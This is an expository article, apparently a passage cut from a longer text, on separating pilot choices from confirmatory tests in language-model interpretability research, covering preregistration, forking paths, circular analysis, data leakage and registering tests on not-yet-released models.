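# Choosing Tasks and Models on Pilot Data Before a Confirmatory Interpretability Test

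## Interpretability claims, pilot data and confirmatory tests

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by what happens inside the model. A typical result is that a language model answers a certain kind of question by first working out an intermediate fact and then using it to produce the answer. Each result is about one model doing one task, a model–task pair that the researcher chose from many. Any explanation will fit some pairs better than others, so a researcher who chooses a pair after seeing the results tests the explanation on evidence selected to fit it.

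The usual remedy is to split the work into two stages. The researcher first makes the design choices on pilot data, which do not count as evidence for the study's main claim. The researcher then runs a confirmatory test, after fixing its hypothesis, data, measure and decision rule before anyone could know the result.

### Internal states, probes and interventions

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token's position. Each of the model's layers updates that vector in turn. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from the AI company Anthropic, the vector encodes little more than the token's identity at the first layer, and at the last layer one matrix multiplication turns it into a score for every possible next token. An internal state is the value of this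 vector at one layer and one position.

A probe is a small model trained to read a specified property from another model's internal states. The researcher runs the large model on many prompts, saves a state from each, and labels the states with the property. The researcher then fits a simple classifier to some of the states and scores it on the rest. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026), a preprint that supplies many of the examples below, used prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The answer depends on a country that the prompt never names. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters), probes could read the country from the state at the last token with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00 from layer 12 on.

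An intervention changes a model's internal state to test whether the output changes as predicted. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found components of the internal state that seemed to stand for Texas. When they suppressed these components and switched on the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

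The two methods can disagree, because information that is easy to read from a state can have no effect on the answer there. At the last token, where the country was easy to read, Merin replaced the entire state with one from a prompt about another country, and the answer did not change. At the city's name, replacing only the part of the state that encodes the country changed the answer 79 percentage points more often than replacing a random part did.

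### Trajectories

A trajectory is an ordered series of internal states. Researchers build such series in four ways.

- Across layers, they stay at one token and follow the vector up the stack. The logit lens, one of the readouts that *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) reviews, applies the model's own output matrix to each intermediate state and so yields a provisional next word for every layer.
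- Across loops, they use models that run the same block of layers several times. Ouro-1.4B makes up to four passes, and Merin read its state in the middle of the first pass and at the end of each.
- Across generated tokens, they hold the layer fixed and move along the text. The series in *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) starts at the last token of the prompt and adds one final-layer state per generated token, so an answer of *T* tokens gives *T* + 1 states.
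- Across training checkpoints, they compare copies of a model saved at different stages of training. A base model and its finished version already make a short series. In such a comparison, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that after the later training, reactions such as empathy or concern about safety show up in the states while the model is still processing the user's message.

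A trajectory interpretation is the claim that a trajectory shows the steps of a computation, such as a plan or a chain of intermediate results. For example, *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) sorts the states of successive reasoning steps into clusters and takes each cluster to represent a function such as problem framing, intermediate verification or factual retrieval. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) treats large movements of the state across layers and generated tokens as a sign of internal reasoning.

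"The country is readable at layer 12" is a claim about one state. "The model works out the country and then looks up its capital" also claims that the model constructed the information, that it carried out the steps in that order, and usually that the answer depends on them. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, distinguishes these claims as content, processing and guidance of the choice, and insists that evidence for one does not establish the next. A future step may be readable because of stored knowledge, or because the probe itself reconstructs the step from the prompt.

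Claims about the order of a model's computation are no safer. Sion points out that layers index successive transformations, so a profile across layers does not necessarily show a process unfolding in time. Even when a model writes out its reasoning step by step, the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) cites findings that several pathways often run in parallel, so an orderly sequence of readouts may reflect only one of them. Claims that a model uses a particular representation are also open to dispute. Some systems feed a hidden state back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word, and many researchers treat these "latent thoughts" as a scratchpad that the model consults. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) argues from causal tests in chess that the model relies on its weights instead.

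### What the researcher knew, and when

The same computation can be pilot, exploratory or confirmatory work, depending on what the researcher knew when making each choice. In a pilot, the design is still open, and the researcher uses the results to settle it. In an exploratory analysis, the researcher looks for patterns with the results in view and forms hypotheses that then need fresh data. In a confirmatory test, the researcher settles everything that could affect the verdict before seeing the result. A post hoc claim is one that the researcher makes, or chooses to test, after seeing the results that bear on it.

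A test in Merin's preprint went through most of these stages. It was meant to show whether a model's state holds the result of a sum or only a mixture of the two numbers being added. The first version compared probe accuracies and failed its positive control, a case where the answer is known to be yes. The model was about to write the result, but the test did not detect it. An exploratory look at the same data suggested that the test failed because the probe could read even random functions of the two numbers almost perfectly, so its accuracy could hardly be higher for the sum. A new version compared shares of variance instead. Because the old data had shaped this version, passing on them would have been weak evidence. Merin therefore froze the test before trying it on fresh controls in two model families, where it passed.

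Researchers can make some choices in a study before seeing the results and others afterwards, so each choice has to be judged separately. Lindsey and colleagues labelled the components in their diagrams before they measured the effect of any intervention, but they chose which prompts to present from those where their method had succeeded. The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call the published cases a biased sample. These cases show that a mechanism exists in some instances, but not how common it is.

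Readers can rarely reconstruct any of this from a finished paper, so researchers use preregistration, a dated, unalterable record of the study plan made before they collect or examine the confirmatory data. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (Binney, Smith and colleagues, 2025), this record lets readers know which aspects of a study the researchers decided before seeing the data and which they added later. Readers can then judge the test's severity, meaning its capacity to prove the prediction false. Results cannot disprove a hypothesis written to match them. Preregistration does not certify quality, and Binney and colleagues add that poor studies can be preregistered and that excellent exploratory work can be done without it.

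The registration date matters less for a language model study than for a clinical trial, because a trial's data do not exist when the plan is registered. A released model can be run at any time, so a researcher can try an analysis, inspect the outcome and revise the analysis at once, as often as they like, as *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) observes. The researcher therefore has to state in the registration what they have already run.

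The last term, null result, means a result that does not show the predicted effect. A null result alone does not show that the effect is absent. At the last token of a word problem, an ordinary probe on Ouro-1.4B read a digit copied from the question with an accuracy of 0.15 to 0.23, compared with 0.10 for guessing. Merin then wrote each problem in ten versions that differed only in that digit, subtracted what the ten states had in common, and read the digit with an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.97. The digit was therefore present even though the first probe had mostly missed it. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) describes an instrument that detected nothing at a position where it also failed its positive control.

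### The open choices

Getting from an idea about a model to a published number requires at least eight choices. Each row below gives a result from Merin's preprint that depended on one of them.

| Choice | A result that depended on it |
|---|---|
| Model | With the same 5,249 training questions, the best ordinary probe read a copied digit at 0.19 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and at 0.43 in Qwen2.5-7B |
| Task | An intermediate sum passed a test in word problems and failed it in bare additions |
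| Prompt | An ordinary probe read the numbers at 0.96–1.00 when prompts differed in nothing else, and poorly when the wording varied too |
| Layer | With more training data, the probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.52 at the last layer and at most 0.29 at the other layers tested |
| Token position | A probe read a copied digit perfectly on the digit's own token and at chance from three tokens later |
| Probe | 0.15–0.23 with the ordinary probe, 0.92–0.97 with the ten-version comparison |
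| Measure | Probe accuracy missed a computed value; shares of variance could still tell it from its rivals |
| Threshold | The sum in word problems cleared a bar of 0.025 but not the 0.15 of an earlier study |

Each of these options is reasonable, so a researcher can switch among them in good faith until the result looks right. Prompts are the easiest to change. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which is about language models that audit code, calls such studies especially exposed because there is no limit to the prompts one can try. A numerical threshold guards against this only if it is set before the analysis. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a claim that misses such a threshold has failed in a specific way, and nobody can silently weaken it.

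*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such choices can change an explanation. It studied circuits, the subsets of a model's internal connections that are supposed to explain a behaviour, in the small model GPT-2 on one grammatical task. It combined the options for seven analytic choices, all taken from published implementations, and translated each resulting circuit into a standard statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement. Two of these statements picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. Of the two most common, one placed the behaviour in the early layers and the other in the late layers. Part of the disagreement was only about circuit size, and the rate fell to 27% when size was held fixed and removed from the statement. The single-author preprint covers only one model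 and one task, but it shows that defensible settings can lead to contradictory explanations.

### One result with two histories

An invented study shows why the timing matters. A researcher believes that a language model solves "start with 4, add 3, double the result, subtract 5" by working out 7 in its earlier layers and 14 in later ones. For each of 100 such problems, the researcher records the layer where a probe reads each of these two running totals most clearly. In 63 problems, the first total is clearest at an earlier layer than the second.

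Suppose the researcher had tried out models and wordings on twenty practice problems, then registered the model, task, prompt, token position, probes and a passing threshold of 60 out of 100 before opening the 100 new problems and running the analysis once. A count of 55 would then have failed the test. If the order in each problem were a coin toss, a count of 63 or more would occur about six times in a thousand, so a count of 63 would be strong evidence that the order is real for this model on this task.

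Suppose instead that the researcher tried four models, five tasks, two token positions and three kinds of probe, reported the best of the 120 combinations, and set the threshold of 60 afterwards. If every problem were a coin toss, the best of 120 independent tries would reach 63 out of 100 about half the time. The 63 is then weak evidence, even though the published text could be identical and the code would reproduce the number exactly. The search has still produced a hypothesis that another 100 problems could test. Even the registered version supports only a claim about the order in which two probes peak. Testing whether the model uses the 7 to get to the 14 requires an intervention.

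### The order of work

A study that keeps selection and testing apart goes through seven steps.

1. Divide the material. Some models, tasks and items go to the pilot, and the rest become the sealed test set, which nobody examines until the plan is frozen. *Before the Word* (2026), on how small language models represent the name of a thing described to them, kept ten pilot items apart from its 200 test items.
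2. Set the criteria. A selection criterion is a written rule that says which model–task pairs enter the confirmatory test. It normally includes a competence gate, a minimum level of task performance, because a model that cannot do the task offers no successful computation to explain.
3. Run the pilot, on the pilot share only, with a positive control to check that the instrument can detect its target.
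4. Decide by the written rule which pairs go forward. The answer may be none.
5. Freeze the plan. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) the decision rule dates from after a pilot on 40 neurons and before the larger run, with three possible outcomes already put into words.
6. Test once, on the sealed data.
7. Report every registered result, the null ones included, together with the pairs that the pilot rejected and each deviation, or recorded departure from the frozen plan. Mahale logged deviations in a file that allows additions but no edits, with the date and a note of whether the decision came before or after sight of the result it affected.

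## How choosing after the results distorts a claim

A researcher who selects and tests on the same data can go wrong in three ways. The effect may not exist, which makes the result a false positive. It may exist but be smaller than the published number. Or the number may be right for the chosen model–task pair while the paper presents it as a fact about language models in general, which is an error of scope. Fresh data from the same pair protect against false positives and exaggeration, but not against errors of scope.

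### False positives

Suppose a researcher tests an explanation on 12 model–task pairs, and the explanation is wrong for all of them. At the usual 5% significance level, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the pairs are independent, the chance of no false positives in all 12 tests is 0.95¹², or 54%, so the chance of at least one is 46%. For *k* pairs, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 23% for 5 pairs, 64% for 20 and 99.8% for 120.

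Pairs in the same study are rarely independent, because they share prompts, labels and sometimes a base model. A quirk in the prompts can therefore push several estimates the same way. If all 12 estimates were perfectly correlated, the researcher would in effect have run one test, and the chance of a false positive would be 5%. If the correlation between every two estimates is 0.5, the chance is about 27% (for one-sided tests and normally distributed estimates).

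Correlation makes false positives cluster, although their expected number stays at 12 × 0.05 = 0.6. Among searches that produce at least one false positive, the average number is 1.3 when the pairs are independent and 2.2 when the correlation is 0.5. Agreement between two or three models that saw the same prompts can therefore look like replication when a single chance fluctuation produced all of the results.

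Whatever the correlation, the chance of a false positive cannot exceed 12 × 5% = 60%. A researcher who tests each pair at a twelfth of 5% therefore keeps the overall chance at or below 5%. This correction works only if the researcher counts every pair tried.

### Exaggeration

Suppose the researcher reports an effect size, such as a probe's accuracy above chance. With about 150 yes-or-no items, the standard error (the typical random error in an estimate) is 0.04. If no pair has a real effect, a single estimate averages zero, but the largest of 12 independent estimates averages 1.63 standard errors above zero, so the best pair will show an effect of about +0.065 on average. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.5 between pairs, that average falls to about +0.046.

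The search inflates real effects too. If the true effect is +0.03 in every pair, the best pair's measured effect averages +0.095, more than three times the true value. A researcher who plans a follow-up around +0.095 will use about a tenth of the items needed, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

More items reduce this error. With a hundred times as many, the standard error falls to 0.004 and the best null pair reaches only +0.0065. Interpretability researchers can often add this many items, since new prompts are easy to produce.

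### Scope

An effect usually varies from pair to pair, so a search favours pairs where the effect is truly strong as well as pairs whose results were high by chance. The table gives average results for 12 independent pairs with a standard error of 0.04. In the last row, the true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.04.

| True effects | Best pair, on the data that selected it | Same pair, fresh data | Average over all pairs |
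|---|---|---|---|
| None in any pair | +0.065 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.03 in every pair | +0.095 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Varying around zero | +0.092 | +0.046 | 0 |

Testing the chosen pair on fresh data removes the bias that selection added to the estimate. It also returns the false-positive rate to 5%, provided that the researcher tests only that pair, and only once. If that test fails and the researcher tries the runner-up, the second test adds another chance of a false positive, so the overall rate can exceed 5% again.

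In the last row, half of the +0.092 is luck and disappears with fresh data. The other +0.046 is a real property of the best pair and will keep replicating on that pair, but it does not hold for models in general, because the average effect is zero. To support a general claim, the researcher would have to draw new pairs by a rule fixed in advance and report all of them. Otherwise, the researcher has to name the pair that the claim is based on.

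### Circular analysis in brain imaging

Neuroscientists faced this problem well before interpretability researchers did. A functional MRI scan records activity in about 100,000 small volumes of brain, called voxels, and researchers often analyse only the voxels that respond to a task. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call using the same data for selection and analysis "double dipping". They say it invalidates a test unless the test's result would be independent of the selection criterion if there were no effect.

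Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed this distortion using brain scans of volunteers who looked at pictures of objects. The volunteers judged whether each object was animate in one task and whether it was pleasant in the other. The researchers wanted to know whether activity in one brain region revealed the kind of object and the task. They chose the responsive voxels using all the scanning runs, then trained a classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones. It identified both the object category and the task with over 90% accuracy. They then put random numbers through the same analysis and got equivalent results.

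Once they selected the voxels on independent data, accuracy fell to chance for both the random numbers and the task. Accuracy for the object category fell to about 75% but remained significant. The double dipping had produced one false positive and exaggerated one real effect.

The selection used both the odd and the even runs, so neither half was unseen data, though a reader could easily have accepted the split as a proper test. An interpretability researcher makes the same mistake by choosing the best layer on all the prompts before dividing them into training and test prompts for the probe.

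A strict selection threshold does not prevent this distortion. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues created a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They located it correctly by comparing A with D at a strict threshold, but some voxels at its edge passed the threshold because noise had raised their response to A. Testing A against B on the same data then produced a significant difference in 20 of 100 simulations, whereas a valid test at the 5% level would produce one in about five.

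*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a smaller version of this problem. A group of neurons shows no overall change after a manipulation, so the researchers split the neurons by baseline activity and find that the quiet ones became more active. Some of those neurons were quiet at baseline only by chance and would have become more active anyway. A researcher would make the same mistake by sorting models by their first probe score and then reporting that the weak ones had improved.

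Of the 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 42% contained at least one circular analysis, and another 14% gave too little information to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues note that the distortion may be slight or may affect a side result, so the papers' main claims are not necessarily wrong. But circularity makes results appear to fit the hypothesis better, which makes them more attractive to authors and editors. It can also happen unintentionally, because, according to *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, researchers often alternate for months between preliminary plots and tests until they no longer know which came first.

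Kriegeskorte and colleagues set aside another bias, the selective reporting of accurate results. This is the error of scope, in which every number is correct but readers see only the favourable ones.

### Forking paths and hypotheses written afterwards

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that such criticism can apply even to researchers who ran only one analysis. Researchers often offer that defense, and Gelman and Loken accept that it is usually true. But a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect, so it depends on what the researcher would have done with other data. In their notation, a preregistered test is *T*(*y*; *φ*), where *y* is the data and *φ* is the set of analytic choices, fixed beforehand. If the choices depend on the data, the test is *T*(*y*; *φ*(*y*)). The researcher still computes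 only one test, but would have computed a different one with different data.

Gelman and Loken discuss a psychology paper which reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. The researchers replied that they had planned to test only that hypothesis. Gelman and Loken accept this, but note that a pattern in red alone, or in pink alone, would have fit the theory equally well. The choice of days was also flexible. The researchers compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, while a similar paper in the same journal that year compared days 7–14 with days 17–25.

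Interpretability researchers have the same freedom. A researcher who sees an intermediate result most clearly at layer 14 and runs a single test there would have tested layer 20 if the result had been clearest there. The researcher can't correct for the number of attempts, because nobody can list the analyses they would have run if the data had come out differently. Gelman and Loken add that this problem matters most when effects are small and measurements are noisy, and much less when real differences and samples are large. If an intervention changes the answer on nearly every prompt, the effect is unlikely to result from choosing the analysis after seeing the data, although its scope may still be narrow.

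Kerr (1998) coined the word "HARKing", short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", for presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as if it had preceded them. His survey data suggest that some forms of the practice are common and that many researchers consider them inappropriate. If the study of the 12 pairs were written up this way, the paper would explain why theory had pointed to the winning model all along and would omit that 12 pairs had been tried. Readers could then neither correct for the search nor know that there had been one.

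Researchers dispute whether HARKing does more harm than good. Kerr suspected that it does but conceded that the question was open. In *The Costs of HARKing*, Rubin (2019) disputes the twelve harms that Kerr proposed. *HARKing: From Misdiagnosis to Misprescription* sets out conditions under which the practice makes findings more reliable and conditions under which it makes them less reliable. The calculations above depend on whether the data that suggested a hypothesis are also used to test it, and on whether readers learn how many alternatives the researcher tried, so they are the same whoever is right in this dispute.

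### A pattern that belonged to one corpus

In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, a preprint on open-weight models, Jiang and Zhang (2026) caught several errors of scope in their own results. They studied Mamba, a family of language models that carry a compressed running state through a text instead of looking back at every earlier token. A gate controls how strongly each token writes to that state. In Mamba-2, a group of channels called a head shares one gate. The gates open unusually wide at boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the marker that opens a text, a pattern Jiang and Zhang call the state sink.

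To find the heads involved, they recorded gate activity on 30 documents from wikitext-2, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. In the Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, 254 heads, about 5% of the total, responded to the opening marker and to no other kind of boundary token they checked. They then switched these heads off and measured, in nats, how much worse the model predicted the next token. A prediction one nat worse gives the correct token about 2.7 times less probability. They preregistered the design and the main predictions, then ran 6,048 combinations of model, intervention, heads, layers and target on wikitext-2. Afterwards they repeated 102 of them on Pile-10k, a mixture of code, web text and books.

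Three patterns from wikitext-2 did not reappear:

- With the 254 heads off, the loss on wikitext-2 rose by 7.32 nats at line breaks and by 1.73 nats on the first tokens of a text. Heads selected for the opening marker thus seemed to matter four times as much for line breaks. On Pile-10k the figures were 1.64 and 2.39, so the order was reversed.
- An intervention on units that respond to line breaks had effects of +0.58, −0.05, −0.15 and −0.58 nats across four models, which looked like a reversal that emerges with scale. On Pile-10k all four values lay within 0.04 of zero.
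- In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, switching off a different set of heads in certain layers hurt prediction at the start of a text (+2.30) and helped it at line breaks (−1.79). On Pile-10k it hurt both (+2.00 and +1.77).

Noise is unlikely to explain the first of these failures. The 95% interval around the 7.32 ran from 6.64 to 7.93, so more Wikipedia articles would probably have confirmed the figure. Jiang and Zhang suspect that differences in layout between the corpora caused the failure, but they did not test this. Wikipedia articles use line breaks consistently, while in Pile-10k a line break may end a function, an item in a list or a line of verse. Preregistration did not protect against this failure because the registered design covered only one corpus.

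Jiang and Zhang's central result did carry over to a second corpus. On wikitext-2, switching off the 254 labelled heads raised the loss at the start of a text by 1.84 nats more than switching off the same number of random heads. On Pile-10k, the difference was 2.26 nats. Jiang and Zhang limit their main causal claims to results that held on both corpora. But the labels came only from wikitext-2, so the Pile-10k result shows that the labelled heads matter there too, not that a search on Pile-10k would have found the same heads. They also warn that results which share a model, a corpus or a set of heads are not independent, so they count conditions in which an effect holds, not separate replications.

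The preprint's title refers to a further problem of scope. When Jiang and Zhang instead selected the 254 heads with the highest activation, only 13 were in the original set. Yet switching off the new set worsened performance by 2.40 nats more than switching off random heads, compared with 1.70 for the original set in the same analysis. A researcher who had tried only one rule could have called either set the mechanism. Jiang and Zhang added this comparison while revising the paper and label it post hoc.

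### The interpretability illusion

Findings that hold on only one corpus have appeared in interpretability before. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model that turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron, ranked the sentences of a corpus by how strongly they activated it, and read the top sentences. In pilot experiments on a single corpus, many neurons seemed to have a clear meaning. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to sentences asking what a song means. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates and reported historical events. On novels, its top sentences described characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

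Bolukbasi and colleagues then checked whether people were imagining the patterns. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set came from the top of a ranking or was drawn at random. Both annotators saw a pattern in 20 of 25 sets taken from a neuron's top-ranked sentences, but in only 4 of 29 randomly drawn sets, so the patterns were mostly real. But sentences ranked along random directions in the vector space showed patterns about as often, in 27 of 33 sets. The average neuron also had 2.5 different patterns across four corpora.

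Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by the geometry of BERT's vector space. Each corpus occupies its own region of that space, and sentences close together in it tend to resemble each other. The top ten sentences along almost any direction therefore often come from one neighbourhood and share a topic, but that topic changes with the corpus. The researchers had picked their neurons at random, so using a single corpus was enough to create the illusion without anyone selecting favourable examples.

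A few directions in BERT do seem to keep their meaning across all four corpora, so the study does not show that BERT's neurons are meaningless. For 915 common tokens, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. It did for 23–30% of neuron–token combinations within a single corpus, but for only 1.9% in all four. If chance alone had ordered the frequencies independently in each corpus, that last share would have been about one in 13 million.

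Later work has sometimes stated the finding more strongly. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) takes it to mean that none of the concepts found in a dataset reflects what a single neuron encodes. The same paper discusses avoiding the corpus by generating artificial inputs that activate a neuron, but these are often ungrammatical, so the neuron may be responding to something like repetition instead of a concept. Interventions do not fully solve the problem either. Bolukbasi and colleagues only observed activations, but Jiang and Zhang switched components off and still obtained large effects that held on one corpus but not on another.

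### The objection from exploration

Interpretability researchers have made much of their progress by looking for cases that work. Lindsey and colleagues published a biased sample, but it still showed how a model infers Austin from Dallas through the intermediate step of Texas. A researcher can hardly register a hypothesis about a mechanism before seeing any evidence of it. On this view, strict rules about selection would mostly prevent discoveries.

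Gelman and Loken agree with much of this. They write that they could never have formulated the most important hypotheses in their own applied research in advance, and that preregistration would be almost meaningless for election data that they and others already know well. *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* (2024) reports on a workshop that used the garden of forking paths as a theme for understanding open-ended exploration, leaving p-values aside. Gelman and Loken also sympathize with researchers who acknowledge that their analysis would have differed with other data and say "we found what we found". But those researchers can no longer cite the p-value as evidence that chance is an unlikely explanation.

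Exploration is legitimate if the researcher reports the search and follows it with a separate test. Gelman and Loken point to a study by Nosek, Spies and Motyl, who found a large and significant relation between political attitudes and perceptual judgement. Before publishing, they collected a large new sample and repeated the analysis under a fixed plan. Based on the first result, the replication had more than a 99% chance of success, but it failed, with a p-value of 0.59.

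How much testing a discovery needs depends on the claim. To show that a mechanism exists in one model on one task, a researcher can search as widely as they like and then confirm the best case on fresh prompts. To say how common the mechanism is, they must also count the cases where the search found nothing. Interpretability researchers can usually write new prompts for a second test, whereas political scientists cannot collect new wars or financial crises. But being able to get new data so easily also makes it easier to p-hack, which means reworking an analysis until its result is significant.

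The second test takes resources away from exploration. Gelman and Loken suggest that researchers run half as many original experiments and pair each one with a preregistered replication. In interpretability, the second test may take fewer resources, because researchers search many model–task pairs but run the confirmatory test only on the few they select.

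## Dividing models, tasks and data before the pilot

When researchers set test material aside before the pilot, they have to decide what counts as separate, since two prompts may differ by one word and two models may be versions of the same base model. Pilot and test material can differ at five levels:

- Items are single prompts, such as one arithmetic problem.
- Families are groups of related items, such as all versions of one word problem or all prompts about one city.
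- Tasks are kinds of problem, such as arithmetic or recalling capitals.
- Random seeds are the starting numbers for anything the study does by chance, such as training a model, fitting a probe or sampling an answer.
- Models can also come in families. Two models fine-tuned from the same base share most of what they learned, so a strict division puts both on the same side.

### Why splitting by row leaks

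Researchers often build a dataset by filling in templates, then randomly assign its rows to training and test sets. Suppose a researcher writes 20 prompts about each of 50 cities, giving 1,000 rows, to test whether a model's internal state encodes some property of the city. To show the effect of a leak between the training and test sets, suppose also that each city's label is assigned by coin toss, so the labels reflect no real property of the cities.

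The researcher trains a probe on 800 random rows and tests it on the other 200. On average, each test row has 15 training rows about the same city, all with the same label. States from prompts about the same city tend to be similar, and each state contains thousands of numbers, so a linear probe can learn the label for each of the 50 cities. It could score close to 100% on the test rows. If the researcher instead trains the probe on 40 cities and tests it on the other 10, the probe will score 50% on average.

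Splitting by city also shows how little data there is. If the probe gets each city either right in all 20 prompts or wrong in all 20, the 200 test rows amount to only 10 independent observations. The standard error is then about 0.16, not the 0.035 that 200 independent rows would give. If the same 20 wordings appear on both sides of the split, the test covers only those wordings, and a claim about other wordings requires new templates as well as new cities.

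Published pipelines contain leaks of this kind. The toolkit delphi has a language model write an explanation of a feature (a component of another model's internal state) from one set of examples, then tests the explanation on a second set. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* reports that delphi resets its random number generator to the same seed before drawing each set, so for every feature, 10 of the 50 test examples were also among those used to write the explanation.

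*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a preprint about training language models to estimate which of their own answers are reliable. Gao, Hu and colleagues checked for repeated questions by comparing their text, ignoring capitals and spacing. In total, 24 of 1,000 validation questions repeated a question from the training or development data, and they kept such repeats out of the final test set. This check finds only exact repeats, so it would miss the same problem with different numbers.

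A model may also have seen the test items during its own training, and researchers cannot undo this by splitting the data. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* compares Jev, a commercial model, with GPT-4 on neuron data that OpenAI published in 2023, and cannot rule out that Jev was trained on those data. It also tests Jev on previously unpublished neural activations, where earlier exposure to the data is a much less likely explanation for a good score.

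### What each level supports

| New in the confirmatory test | What a success supports |
|---|---|
| Items from the same families | The pattern was not a fluke of the pilot items, for this model–task pair and these families |
| Families | The pattern holds for this pair beyond the subjects or wordings in the pilot |
| Tasks | The pattern holds for this model in more than one kind of problem |
| Seeds | The pattern does not depend on one training run, probe fit or sampled answer |
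| Models | The pattern holds beyond the model on which the researcher developed the test |

The sample size at each level is the number of new units at that level, so testing one model on ten thousand new prompts still gives a sample size of one at the model level. Suppose a researcher draws five new models at random from some population and finds the pattern in all five. At 95% confidence, the pattern could still be missing from up to 45% of that population. If the researcher had drawn only one model and found the pattern in it, the pattern could be missing from up to 95%.

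Gao and colleagues give an example of this with seeds. They compared their training method with a standard form of reinforcement learning on a task in which a small model checks proposed answers to maths problems. Over three seeds, their method was 2.7 percentage points less accurate on average, mostly because of one seed. They then committed to an analysis and trained the model with each method on two more seeds. The differences for these seeds were +2.9 and −4.7 points, which brought the average over all five to −2.0.

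The 95% interval for this average ran from −3.4 to −0.5 when they allowed only the test items to vary, and from −4.7 to +0.9 when they allowed the seeds to vary too. The first interval supports a claim about the ten models they trained, but a claim about the training method requires the second, which includes zero.

### Registering a test for a model that does not exist yet

Keeping pilot and confirmatory models separate is harder than keeping items separate, because anyone can run a released model and readers cannot check whether the researcher ran the confirmatory model during the pilot. Thomas and colleagues avoid this problem by testing on a model that nobody outside its developer could have run before the procedure was registered. The researcher develops the procedure on current models and registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible. The confirmatory test then uses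 the first eligible model released after the registration.

They evaluated this protocol on studies that use language models to label data, with two tasks in which there was no effect to find:

- In the review task, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. The reviews predate the wide public release of large language models, so any substantial share of AI labels is false. Thomas and colleagues counted 3% or more as a successful p-hack.
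- In the diary task, models saw 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day truly had fewer about half the time, so they counted 53% or more as a successful p-hack.

The pilot tested 11 configurations on 14 released models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The configurations differed in wording, worked examples, output randomness and the number of items per prompt. In one configuration, the prompt described the researcher's method as promising and included instructions for treating unclear cases.

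On 25 March 2026 they registered the datasets, configurations, thresholds, treatment of invalid answers and eligibility rule. An eligible model had to be a general-purpose chat model from one of the four companies, released after the registration and listed on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. The rule excluded small versions, special-purpose models such as those for coding, and any model that gave invalid answers more than half the time. Thomas and colleagues advise making such rules precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies.

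The first eligible model was xAI's Grok 4.20, released six days later. Seven combinations of task and configuration had produced a successful p-hack on GPT 5.4, the last model released before the registration, but only one of them did so on Grok 4.20. The registration did not list GPT 5.4 among the pilot models, but using it for the comparison did not exaggerate the drop. Five combinations had worked on the model before it, GPT 5.3 Chat, and none of them worked on Grok 4.20.

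Thomas and colleagues then tested five later models as exploratory follow-ups: Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 (Anthropic), GPT 5.5 (OpenAI), Grok 4.3 (xAI) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google). Across all 20 models in order of release, p-hacks failed to carry over to the next model in 17 of 23 cases in the review task (74%) and 32 of 44 in the diary task (73%). The failure rate stayed at 60% or more when they assumed a researcher who registers either the configuration that scored highest on the latest model or the one that had worked most often so far.

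These rates probably overstate the effect of changing the model. A coin toss would reach the threshold of 53 out of 100 in 31% of attempts, so many of the diary results that reached it may be luck. Of the 184 valid diary results in the published table, 76% missed the threshold, so a configuration that had just worked failed on the next model about as often as one picked at random. New diaries on the same model might have exposed most of these p-hacks too. In the review task, only 12% of all results reached the threshold, but 26% of the p-hacks carried over, so some configurations there did have a lasting effect.

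Registration matters more than the new model, because at least one configuration still produced a false result on four of the six models released after the registration. A researcher who had waited for a new model without registering anything could have searched the configurations again and found one of these false results.

The protocol did not seem to hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries to create a true difference, the next model detected it about as often as the original model did on resampled diaries. The median wait for the next eligible release was also short, at about ten days.

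### Whether this works for internal states

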